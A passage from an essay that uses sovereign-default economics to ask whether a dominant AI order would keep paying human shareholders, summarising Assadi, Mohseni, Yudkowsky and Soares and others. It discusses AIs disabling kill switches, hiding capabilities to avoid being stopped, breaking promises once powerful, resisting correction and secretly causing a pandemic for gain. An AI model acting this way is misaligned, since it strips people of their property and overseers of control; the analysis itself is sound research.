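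Courts could deny AI systems legal standing by refusing to enforce their contracts or recognise their property. This would hurt AI systems only if they already had such rights and their trading partners cared what courts decide. The court order against Argentina worked because a bank in New York obeyed the judge. AI systems that traded mostly with each other, and moved money through their own systems, might not depend on anyone who would obey.

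Humans could also threaten to shut AI systems down or destroy them, as with the kill switch that Trammell and Ho describe. To carry out the threat, they would need physical access to the machines, no copies could be running elsewhere, and they would have to act before the AI systems could disable the switch or attack. The threat would deter only if the AI order would lose more from a fight than it saved by not paying. It is an especially poor threat for a shareholder to make, because carrying it out destroys the machines that earn the dividends.

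All these sanctions depend on a kind of control that humans would, by definition, have lost to a dominant AI order. They could protect human claims during a transition, while AI systems still relied on human factories, power stations and courts. But the AI systems could later renegotiate any promise humans extracted in those years, as a debtor country can reopen its agreements, and by then humans might have nothing left to threaten.

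Even during the transition, most people with claims would lack leverage. A pensioner who owns shares in an AI company controls no chip factory or power station, and would need a government or a large company to act on her behalf. Before 1914, bondholders got that kind of help mainly when it suited their governments. A government that relied on AI for its defence or tax revenue might prefer to let the shareholders lose their money, or might compensate them itself to keep the AI systems running. In the 1980s, Bulow and Rogoff similarly warned that banks and debtor countries could get Western taxpayers to contribute to a settlement, because those taxpayers' own countries would suffer if trade broke down.

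## The view that default costs the sovereign most at home

A default can hurt people in the debtor country even if no creditor retaliates. Local banks may hold the government's bonds, and voters may blame whoever was in office. Panizza and colleagues found more support for explanations based on these domestic costs than for those based on sanctions or exclusion from foreign lending. But a government that wanted to spare its own people could pay them and default only on foreigners, so economists who hold this view have to explain why it doesn't.

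### Banks that hold their own government's bonds

Government bonds are a convenient place for banks to keep money until good lending opportunities come along. *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* (Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, 2014) models what happens to these banks when the government defaults. A bank that holds the bonds loses some of its capital. Depositors will trust a bank with only so much money for each dollar of capital, so the bank has to cut its lending by several dollars for every dollar it loses. Firms that relied on those loans then invest less.

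Suppose a government owes 100, of which foreigners hold 30 and domestic banks hold 70. If it defaults on everyone, the country keeps the 30 that would have gone abroad, while the other 70 stays with taxpayers instead of going to the banks. But if each dollar of bank capital supports five dollars of lending, the banks' loss of 70 cuts lending by 350. If each dollar lent adds ten cents to national income, the country loses 35, so it does slightly better by paying. If each dollar of capital supported only four dollars of lending, the loss would be 28 and the government would default. Even at five dollars, it would default if the banks held 60 and foreigners 40, because it would save 40 and lose 30.

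In the model, better legal protection for lenders lets banks borrow more against their capital. A default then does more damage, which makes the government less likely to default.

Gennaioli and colleagues counted 110 defaults between 1980 and 2005. In a sample of 46 countries, they estimated that a default reduced the flow of private credit by 2.5 percent of national income. The fall was about twice as large where banks held unusually many government bonds, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Banking trouble may have caused some of the defaults, since a banking crisis had already begun before 30 of the 110. The fall in credit remained after they allowed for earlier banking crises, but Gill notes that the costs of a default are often hard to separate from those of the crises around it.

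In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Viral Acharya and Raghuram Rajan argue that some governments may tie their banks to their debts on purpose. When European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010, the banks held a large share of their government bonds in their own countries' debt, especially in the countries most likely to default. Acharya and Rajan suggest that these countries were reassuring new lenders by making default ruinous at home. They accept that other explanations are possible, such as governments pressing banks to buy bonds that nobody else wanted.

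This doesn't explain why poor countries with small banking systems pay. Acharya and Rajan argue that their governments pay because they are short-sighted. A government that owes 10 this year and can borrow 12 if it repays has 2 left to spend, and its successors inherit the larger debt. Lenders make the new loans because they expect the country to grow rich enough for default to hurt it. A more patient government would worry about repaying the new loan, so it would have less reason to keep paying the old ones. In the repayment condition, by contrast, patience makes a debtor more likely to pay.

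Acharya and Rajan also criticise a proposal by Bruegel, a European think tank, for eurozone countries to issue two kinds of bond. The countries would jointly guarantee the "blue" bonds, which domestic banks would hold. Each country alone would be responsible for its "red" bonds, and its banks could not own them. Acharya and Rajan see very little reason for a country to repay its red bonds, since a default on them would hardly affect its banks.

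### Selling to someone the government will pay

In theory, foreigners can get their money back even from a government that never pays them, because they can sell their bonds to its citizens. Broner, Martin and Ventura, in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, assume that creditors cannot punish a default and that the government will pay only its own citizens. A bond is then worthless to a foreigner who keeps it, but a citizen who buys it can collect the full amount. If it sells for half its face value, the buyer doubles her money, so citizens bid the price up until it reaches face value.

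Suppose every citizen starts with 100, and foreigners hold bonds worth 20 for each citizen. Half of the citizens buy all the bonds, each paying 40. After trading ends, the government decides whether to tax everyone 20 and pay the bondholders. The table shows how much each person ends up with.

| Outcome | Citizens who buy | Citizens who don't buy | Average citizen | Foreigners, per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
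| Nobody buys, government defaults | none | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Half buy, government pays | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Half buy, government defaults | 60 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Once citizens have bought the bonds from foreigners, a default cannot make the country richer, because the foreigners have already been paid. It would only transfer money from citizens who bought bonds to citizens who didn't. A government that dislikes making some citizens poorer than others therefore repays. All the citizens would have been better off if none had bought, but each can profit by buying while the others hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma among the citizens, and it benefits the foreigners.

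The result depends on what citizens expect. If they think the government will pay nobody, they won't buy its bonds, and foreigners who foresee this won't lend. Broner and colleagues consider this outcome fragile because a government with no bonds to default on gains nothing by refusing to enforce payment. Even a slight preference for honouring contracts would then lead it to enforce them, as long as nobody's behaviour depends on past defaults.

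The mechanism works even if the government can distinguish foreigners from citizens, as Broner and colleagues assume it can. To defeat it, the government would also have to know which bonds foreigners used to own and refuse to pay on those, no matter who holds them now. Acharya and Rajan similarly say that a government may be unable to single out foreigners because it cannot track their bond sales to citizens.

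The government could also try to stop the sales by taxing them or forbidding payments abroad, as Ukraine did in one of the few recent defaults in which foreigners lost more than domestic holders. But a ban on payments abroad can also block imports, which hurts a country that needs them. The government could instead announce the default before trading begins, so that nobody will buy. It would then have to default on the bonds its citizens already hold too, because if it still paid citizens, foreigners could sell to them. Broner and colleagues show that longer-dated bonds can help, since foreigners can sell them back before the government has to decide whether to pay.

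If the citizens act as a single buyer, foreigners get nothing, because that buyer knows that any money it pays them leaves the country and that the government will default on whatever it doesn't buy. With one large buyer and many small ones, the price is between zero and face value. Let M be the small buyers' money and B the total face value of the bonds, with M less than B. In the model, each dollar of bonds sells for √(M/B) dollars. If the small buyers can afford a quarter of the bonds at face value, the price is 50 cents. It gets that high because the large buyer would rather buy back its own debts at a discount than pay the small buyers in full later. Creditors who band together don't get a better price, since the price depends on how much the buyers compete.

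Broner and colleagues cite Tomz's finding that emerging-market governments that borrowed through both bank loans and bonds defaulted substantially more often on the loans, which were harder to resell. This fits their theory, but governments may also have defaulted more often on loans because it is easier to renegotiate with a few banks than with thousands of bondholders.

### Who holds power over the government

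The resale mechanism assumes that the government minds hurting the citizens who hold its bonds. It is most likely to mind if those citizens, or people who share their interests, have power over it. In the classic version of this argument, published in 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that Parliament's new control over the Crown's finances after England's 1688 revolution made the Crown's promises to lenders more believable.

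David Stasavage and others argue that democracies borrow on better terms because parliaments and independent courts restrain governments that would like to default. Gill explains that this "democratic advantage" is disputed. Elected politicians may default to stay in office, and a parliament protects lenders only if enough of its members want the debt repaid.

In *Why Not Default?* (2019), one of the books Gill reviews, Jerome Roos asks why heavily indebted countries on the edge of the world economy so often keep paying. They depend on private lenders who act together and on official lenders who attach conditions to new loans. Roos also emphasises the local elites who keep control of financial policy because they can attract foreign credit. These elites expect a default to cost them a great deal, while the spending cuts needed to avoid one often fall on other people. On this account, the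 government pays as long as these elites stay in charge.

Mexico kept paying throughout the 1980s, which Roos attributes partly to muted popular opposition. Argentina also went to great lengths to pay at first. But years of austerity brought mass demonstrations and turned public opinion towards default, and the government suspended payments in 2001. *Tax Revolts and Sovereign Defaults* presents a formal model in which a revolt can similarly make default more likely, by removing a ruling party that rarely defaults.

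Politicians who default often lose office. The economists Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza examined democracies that defaulted between 1980 and 2003. Ruling coalitions lost votes in 18 of the 19 countries for which the economists had election results, and their support fell by 16 percentage points on average. In normal times, a country's top economic official, usually the finance minister, had about a 19 percent chance of being replaced. After a default on bonds, the chance rose to more than 40 percent. Voters may have been angry about the economic slump rather than the default itself, but these odds still give a finance minister a strong reason to delay default, even when the country would be better off defaulting sooner.

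Leaders' fear of losing office may give foreign creditors little protection. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov (2018) studied defaults on domestic and foreign debt separately in a large historical sample. Only default on domestic debt made leaders more likely to lose office, according to a summary of their research in BEROC's *Political Responsibility for Economic Crises*. They suggest that voters do not directly feel a default on foreigners. If that is right, the fear protects foreigners mainly when the government cannot default on them without also hurting voters.

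### Governments that default on their own citizens

Governments do sometimes default at home. In *The Forgotten History of Domestic Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) counted 68 overt defaults on domestic debt, which is issued under a country's own law and mostly held by its residents, and 250 on external debt since 1800. In the domestic defaults, some governments cut the interest or the amount owed, some forced holders to swap their bonds for others, and some stopped paying.

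These figures are some evidence that governments find it harder to default at home, because domestic debt made up almost two thirds of all public debt in the 64 countries for which Reinhart and Rogoff had long records. Domestic defaults also tended to come in deeper crises, when output collapsed and inflation soared. But the count of 68 domestic defaults is certainly too low. Argentina's large domestic default in 1989 is little known outside the country, whereas its 1982 and 2001 defaults attracted international attention because it also stopped paying foreigners.

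The count also leaves out governments that paid their debts in money that had lost much of its value. In India in 1973, banks lent to one another at 6.6 percent interest while inflation was 21.2 percent. A lender earning that rate would have lost about 12 percent of their purchasing power in a year, even though the borrower had paid in full.

A government may default even on domestic bondholders if it decides that other citizens matter more or that every alternative is worse. This weakens the protection that foreigners get from holding the same bonds, since a government desperate enough to hurt its own bondholders can default on everyone.

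### If AIs held the same claims as humans

These economists do not discuss AI, but their reasoning suggests that human claims would be safer if powerful AIs held the same instruments. Suppose AIs own shares in the same companies as human pensioners and use those shares as collateral for loans to one another. Humans hold 5 percent of the shares and AIs hold the rest. If the dominant AIs cancelled every share, they would save only the 5 percent owed to humans and would disrupt the finances of the AIs that held the other 95 percent. Humans might therefore be safer with a small fraction of the shares than with a large one.

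This protection disappears if the AI order can cancel human-held shares without cancelling AI-held ones, and it probably could. Companies and brokers keep records of who owns what, and an AI order that managed those records could find human shareholders much more easily than a finance ministry can find foreign bondholders. Humans could invest through funds that also had AI investors, but the order might be able to read the funds' records too. AI leaders who answered only to other AIs might also lose no political support by cancelling human-held shares, much as voters seem to forgive a default on foreigners.

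Humans who expected this could try to sell their shares to AIs. They would get a fair price if many independent AIs competed to buy and the AI order was unwilling to hurt the buyers. Thousands of copies of one system might instead act as a single buyer and offer nothing. If there were also independent AIs with enough money to buy 1 percent of the human claims at face value, the formula in Broner and colleagues' model would give a price of 10 cents on the dollar. But the AI order could cancel every share that a human had owned on some past date, whoever held it now, and AIs that expected this would not buy even at that price.

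The most vulnerable claims would be those that only humans could hold. A government that gave every citizen shares in AI companies might forbid people to sell them, so that nobody gave up a lifetime's income for quick cash. That rule would make the shares resemble Bruegel's red bonds. No AI would lose anything if the AI order stopped paying on them, and their owners could not sell them to an AI that the order was willing to pay.

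A foreign bondholder who sells can take the money home, beyond the reach of the government that would have defaulted. A human living under a dominant AI order who sold her claim, even at a fair price, would receive money or some other asset that the same order could later make worthless. She could spend it immediately on food or medical care, but she couldn't safely save it for her old age.

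## The view that one broken promise destroys trust everywhere

A government that defaults may also lose the trust of people who never lent it anything. A mining company deciding whether to dig, an ally deciding whether to sign a treaty, and a supplier deciding whether to deliver before being paid all rely on the government's word. If they take a default as a sign that its word is worthless, the government could lose investment, treaties and supplier credit as well as access to loans.

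### Partial and general reputation

Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, call a reputation partial if a party's behaviour in one kind of relationship affects trust only in that kind. If a government with a partial reputation defaults on its bonds, it loses only the trust of bondholders. If its reputation is general, anyone who sees it break a promise in one relationship will distrust it in the others. Cole and Kehoe show that a general reputation can support large debts.

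Cole and Kehoe were answering Bulow and Rogoff's objection that a country able to save abroad at market rates need not fear losing its credit. They argue that such a country gets only transient benefits from a good relationship with its bankers, and that these benefits cannot support borrowing, just as nobody lends to a country that plans to stop borrowing one day. But a country also has other relationships that depend on trust, and some of these stay valuable indefinitely. If a default would spoil one of them, the country has a lasting reason to repay. Cole and Kehoe write in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships with Enduring and Transient Beliefs* that Bulow and Rogoff had themselves suggested that having several relationships might change their result.

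A supplier has no reason to punish a government for defaulting on a bondholder, but she can learn from the default, just as Tomz's lenders infer a borrower's type from its record. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) presents a separate model with a committed type of government that cannot default and an opportunistic type that can default at any time. The opportunistic type imitates the committed one until it defaults, which reveals its type. Partners who learn this then leave to protect themselves, without any boycott or sanction.

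This works only if the partners were unsure whether the government was an opportunist. If they already knew it was, they would learn nothing from its default.

### What the other partners conclude

Suppose a government owes 40 and has enough savings that it would lose nothing if lenders never dealt with it again. It also has four other relationships, each worth 1 a year, with foreign investors, a military ally, a trading partner and the firms that supply its ministries on credit. If d is 0.95, losing one of these relationships forever, starting next year, costs the government 0.95/0.05, or 19.

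| Partners who leave after a default | Cost to the government | What it does about the debt of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Defaults |
| One | 19 | Defaults |
| Two | 38 | Defaults |
| Three | 57 | Pays |
| Four | 76 | Pays |

The first row represents a purely partial reputation and the last a fully general one. The debt and the relationships are the same in every row, and only the partners' reactions differ.

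Whether a partner leaves after a default depends on what kinds of government default. Suppose a supplier must spend 50 on goods before the government pays her 100. She will deliver if she thinks the chance of payment is better than even. She believes that of 100 governments like this one, 80 would pay her, and the other 20 would cheat her and also default on foreign bondholders.

A default on foreigners is weak evidence that a government will cheat its other creditors if many governments default on foreigners but pay everyone else. Suppose only 8 of the 80 honest payers would default on foreigners, along with the 20 other governments. Then only 8 of the 28 defaulters would pay her, so after a default she puts her chance of payment at 29 percent and stops delivering. If 40 of the 80 would default on foreigners, her chance is 40 in 60, or 67 percent, and she keeps delivering.

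### Why AIs might fear being next

Guive Assadi makes an argument with a similar structure in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. The essay is about theft and violence rather than debt, so the parallel with Cole and Kehoe is an inference.

Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things such as shares and land. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, Assadi's does not depend on AIs wanting to hire humans. Assadi argues that even if humans did no useful work and lived off their land and shares, AIs would leave them alone, because robbing them would make every other owner's property less secure.

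Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the biggest reason nobody does this is that it would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe. Seizing the property would bring other Americans about $3,000 each. American national income is around $30 trillion a year, so with d at 0.95, a permanent fall of 0.2 percent would cost more than the seizure brought in.

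Assadi cites War Communism as a real case. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolshevik government that had repudiated Russia's foreign debts also nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for all of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people who still grew the food and ran the factories, which gave them less reason to work. Taking shares from humans who lived off them would not reduce output in this way, because those humans would not be working.

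Daniel Filan, the interviewer, makes much the same objection, that AIs could go on respecting the property of anyone who did something useful and take it from everyone else. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will not stay useful. In an example with three generations of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest, the A models still have jobs when humans have none. But better models will one day replace them too, leaving them with only their savings, so they would be foolish to help establish a rule that the strong may rob the useless. Even the C models might expect better models to come along.

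The fear need not be very strong. Suppose humans own 5 percent of all wealth and the AIs divide it in proportion to what they already have, so that an AI with 95 units of wealth ends up with 100. If the precedent adds more than a 5 percent chance that the AI later loses everything, it would have done better, on average, to leave humans alone. If humans owned only 1 percent, any added risk above 1 percent would be enough.

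An AI that expected to remain the strongest forever would not have this fear, but it might depend on weaker AIs that did have it. Filan imagines an economy in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. If the strongest robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centers first, since computers are much easier to destroy than land. And if small, cheap models are best for repetitive jobs, the strongest AIs would have to build more of them anyway.

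The strike is the part of the argument closest to Cole and Kehoe, because partners stop trusting the particular party that did wrong. The fear of being next, by contrast, could restrain even AIs that already knew one another's characters perfectly, because a theft would change the rules they expected, even if they learned nothing new about the thief.

### Three conditions that would defeat the argument

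Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party sticks to because it expects the others to. It doesn't require affection or an instinct for ownership. Among hunter-gatherers, Assadi notes, a skilled hunter who refused to share his kills faced ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Modern humans respect property because it helps them coordinate, and AIs might respect it for the same reason. But AIs would abandon the existing system if they gained more than they lost by moving to a different focal point, and Assadi names three that would leave humans with nothing.

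In one scenario, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. It could rob everyone, because it could meet all its own needs and would have no partners to frighten and no economy to protect. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI software improved itself extremely quickly. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which provides more AI research labour for the next round, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Assadi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1. But during such an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to generate all their own data, so Assadi gives it only a 5 to 10 percent chance. Otherwise,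 AIs would gain power gradually and work alongside humans long enough to depend on the same property system.

AIs could also exclude humans if they cooperated so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would make them cooperate that well. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when each has secrets it cannot safely reveal, or when neither can bind its future self. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

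Assadi thinks a large gap in ability would not be enough either. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand its corporate structures. Humans rob animals instead of trading with them, but Assadi blames this mainly on animals' inability to understand an offer. If ants could understand one, people might pay them to clean pipes. Filan suspects that humans would be in the ants' position in an economy built on ideas they couldn't understand. Assadi thinks humans could keep whatever rights they did understand, if they and AIs had started out in the same property system. However, the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon cannot overrule, and humans facing a dominant AI order would have no such protection.

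The third alternative is a rule that AIs have property rights and humans don't. This seems the most dangerous of the three, because it requires neither a single ruler nor perfect cooperation. An AI that sees another AI rob humans is in the position of the supplier who sees a government default on foreigners. If AIs that deal honestly with one another commonly rob humans, it learns very little from the theft about how the thief will treat other AIs. It need not fear the precedent either, if everyone understands that the rule permits robbing only humans.

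Assadi asks why AIs would draw the line between themselves and humans. Most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and future alliances might include both humans and AIs, or set some AIs against others. Denying AIs rights would make that line more obvious. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people, as when Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. Giving AIs property would blur the line. Assadi thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs meets humans suddenly, much as British settlers met the Tasmanians.

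Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, outpacing the whole economy. Assadi also expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions, and excludes AIs that hate humans. An AI with merely strange goals is less of a problem, since one that wanted only paperclips, for example, could earn money and buy them.

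A system that one theft can destroy also becomes more fragile as the number of AIs grows. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would steal is 63 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system. For this to work, they would have to punish the thief without concluding that property was no longer safe.

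### Other arguments for living under one law

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a shared legal system in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants low prices and safety from thieves, and needn't care much about the locals' values. Once robots far surpass humans, people will have few skills to sell, but Hanson thinks they could still live well on their savings if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. Hanson says much less than Assadi about why robots would keep doing so, which Assadi tries to explain by the fear of being next.

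Other supporters of a shared system emphasise the cost of leaving it. AIs that set up their own economy would have to build factories and power stations that they could otherwise lease from humans, and AIs that stayed might outgrow them. This gives AIs a reason to stay even if they don't fear for their own property, but the reason weakens as they build their own infrastructure.

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) concerns an earlier period, when AIs have goals of their own but are still too weak to take over. As long as humans can shut them down or modify them at will, such AIs have a reason to hide what they want. If they could own property and trade, they could pursue their goals openly. Barnett would also keep some controls on AIs. A paperclip-loving AI of roughly human ability would obey the law because theft might get it imprisoned or deactivated, and then it could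 buy no paperclips. This argument depends on humans being able to punish AIs, so it gives no protection against a dominant AI order, whereas Assadi's is meant to work after humans have lost that power.

Steven Byrnes objects in the comments that an AI will look for ways around any law humans set. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught meant losing everything, its wealth would grow by 20 percent on average. Barnett replies that humans also want different things and mostly live in peace, because their institutions make cooperation worthwhile. Byrnes thinks those institutions work partly because most people badly want to fit in, which AIs may not.

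Secrecy is a problem for Assadi's argument too, since an undiscovered theft cannot frighten other owners. An AI order could hardly hide that it had stopped paying every human shareholder, but it might be able to hide small underpayments each year.

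## The view that a dominant AI would have no reason to pay

A debtor that needs nothing from its creditors, and fears neither them nor anyone who might take their side, has no outside incentive to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, expect a superintelligent AI to be in that position. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care about humans but can still be shut down by them. It promises that if humans let it grow, it will later spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse, because once the AI is superintelligent it will have no practical reason to keep its word, and probably no sense of honour.

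### Why humans could not rely on an AI's word

People sometimes keep promises to others who can no longer help or hurt them. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an accident of evolution. A good reputation is valuable, but its benefits come late, and genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake are hard to evolve. An instinctive dislike of cheating was easier to evolve. They doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same dislike, since an AI could work out case by case whether honesty was in its interest.

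Even humans often fail to honour agreements with a much weaker side. European settlers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had helped them, so betrayal was not inevitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that really can bind its future self. In their example, a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. Humans and the AI would both gain from a deal, but the humans could not tell whether the AI had committed itself, was lying, or was mistaken about what it would later want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone deciding whether to buy a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car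 is more than 80 percent likely to work. A seller who realises that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one.

To rely on a promise, a party needs some way to check that the other will keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, studied computer programs that can read one another's code before playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Superintelligent AIs might make deals this way, but humans can't because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough to predict how its superintelligent successor will choose.

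The successor also makes it harder to judge AIs by their record, as Tomz's lenders judge governments. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a weak AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different people, and point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. Sovereign debt partly supports this, since nearly all outright repudiations came after the original borrower had lost power. But governments change often and repudiation is rare, so most new governments presumably recognise debts they did not take on. They have outside incentives to do so, which Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence would lack.

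### What humans would get if bargaining failed

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that humans and AIs will stay on good terms because they need each other. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the two failed to agree. For humans, that could be less than they had before AI existed, because AIs might fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials. Humans could therefore accept a peaceful agreement that left them worse off than if AI had never been built.

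In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans used to have all of it, but AI lets them do more with each unit, so they can match their old standard of living with less. If AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, humans need 5 percent of the stock.

How much the AI will leave them depends on two quantities. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. The cost of conflict, γ, is the fraction of its full output that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. An AI that does not care about humans will accept only deals that leave them less than

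1 − θ + γ

of the resources. The first part, 1 − θ, is what it gains from human cooperation, and γ is what it saves by avoiding a fight. The table assumes that humans need 5 percent to match their old standard of living, and no more than that to keep supplying whatever the AI needs from them.

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost of conflict to the AI (γ) | Limit on the human share | Can humans match their old standard of living? |
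|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 20% | Yes |
| 97% | 0 | 3% | No |
| 97% | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| 100% | 3% | 3% | No |
| 100% | 6% | 6% | Yes |

A fully independent AI will therefore leave humans enough only if conflict would reduce its output by more than 5 percent. Bulow and Rogoff's creditors have no leverage over a country that doesn't need to trade, but humans in this model keep some leverage over an independent AI as long as they can damage it. That leverage shrinks as the AI grows. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, they can destroy 10 percent of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only 1 percent if it produces 1,000.

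Humans may get less than the AI would be willing to give. Suppose the AI depends on them completely but has all the bargaining power. They need 2 percent of the resources to keep working, and if talks failed they would lose half of what they had before AI. The AI gives them the 2 percent, which leaves them about half as well off as before. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62 percent of them, some division would have left both sides better off without any goodwill from the AI, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

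### How much an independent AI would have to care

If humans can neither help nor hurt the AI, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. In the model, the AI gives human welfare a weight a, between 0 and 1, and its own goals a weight of 1 − a. Its capability is how much of its own goal it could achieve with all the resources. At a capability of 100, leaving humans 5 percent costs it 5 units. Human welfare before AI is about 0.63 on the model's scale, so for the AI to prefer leaving humans that much to leaving them nothing,

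0.63a > 5(1 − a)

which requires a to be above about 0.89. At a capability of 1,000, the same share costs the AI 50 units, and a must be above about 0.99. These are lower bounds, and an AI with all the bargaining power would have to care somewhat more.

The bound stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while resources in human hands go from 20 times as productive as before AI to 200 times. Humans then need only 0.5 percent of resources, so the AI again gives up 5 units and the bound stays at 0.89. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep up indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

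The exact weights mean little because they depend on the units the model uses for each side's payoff. Mohseni's main claim is that the required weight trends towards 1, which happens only if the AI's goals are insatiable. An AI that wanted to solve a fixed list of problems would eventually have little use for more resources, so it would lose little by leaving some to humans. Among settings where the AI was highly independent and in a strong bargaining position, the median required weight was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

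Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm humans who only want to consume. But humans may also want the power to correct the AI, and even an AI with a limited goal would resist correction unless it cared somewhat about humans.

### Deals made while humans still have leverage

Humans might try to settle the terms while they can still stop the AI from becoming independent. The AI could promise them a generous share later, but by then it would be strong enough to break the promise. If they expect that, they may stop its development even though both sides would have gained from continuing. A binding promise would solve the problem. Mohseni recommends building the means of enforcement early, but warns that they would have to bind an AI that might later be clever enough to evade them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, arguing that an AI clever enough to design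 robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass.

A moderate amount of care for humans can make this problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans stopped the AI at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the situations considered when it gave their welfare no weight, and in 86 percent when it gave their welfare a weight of 0.8. The more caring AI already treated them well, so they had more to lose by letting it grow. These losses disappeared only at a weight of about 0.995. Humans also might not know when to stop the AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even one that cared about them would have a reason to hide its abilities.

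Competition among humans weakens their position further. Suppose either of two countries can supply the chips an AI needs, and each would be left with 20 if it made no deal. If one asks for 60, the other can win the contract by asking for 50, and they undercut each other until the price falls to 20, however badly the AI needs the chips. Suppliers could avoid this by acting together, but people outside their coalition might not benefit. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI cares about nobody, this elite remains better off than before AI until the AI is 92 percent independent. To be better off than before AI, everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on their welfare even when it is only 50 percent independent, partly because Mohseni assumes they bargain from a weaker position.

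Humans could also lose their leverage without anyone breaking a contract. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. Millidge expects some of the wealth from an AI economy to go to AIs in the same way, and expects the AIs running companies to have more practical control than distant shareholders. If human wealth grew by 10 percent a year and the whole economy by 20 percent, humans who began by owning everything would be more than 100 times richer after 50 years but would own about 1 percent of the economy.

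Millidge thinks most people might still live extremely well. In the comments on the essay's LessWrong version, one reader points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. But those heirs rely on courts that recognise their property. Another commenter doubts that a very powerful AI would keep human property law if it disliked the results.

### Objections to Mohseni's argument

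Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply animal cells with energy, descend from organisms that once lived independently and now live inside other cells. Mohseni replies that mitochondria survive because cells need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing their essential work. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated species can also survive because humans control their breeding, but people who hope for a partnership with AI do not have that arrangement in mind.

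A more serious objection is that an AI with no need for humans might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had before AI, as long as the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. This would protect a farmer who can go on growing food on her land better than a pensioner who needs the AI to keep paying dividends on her shares.

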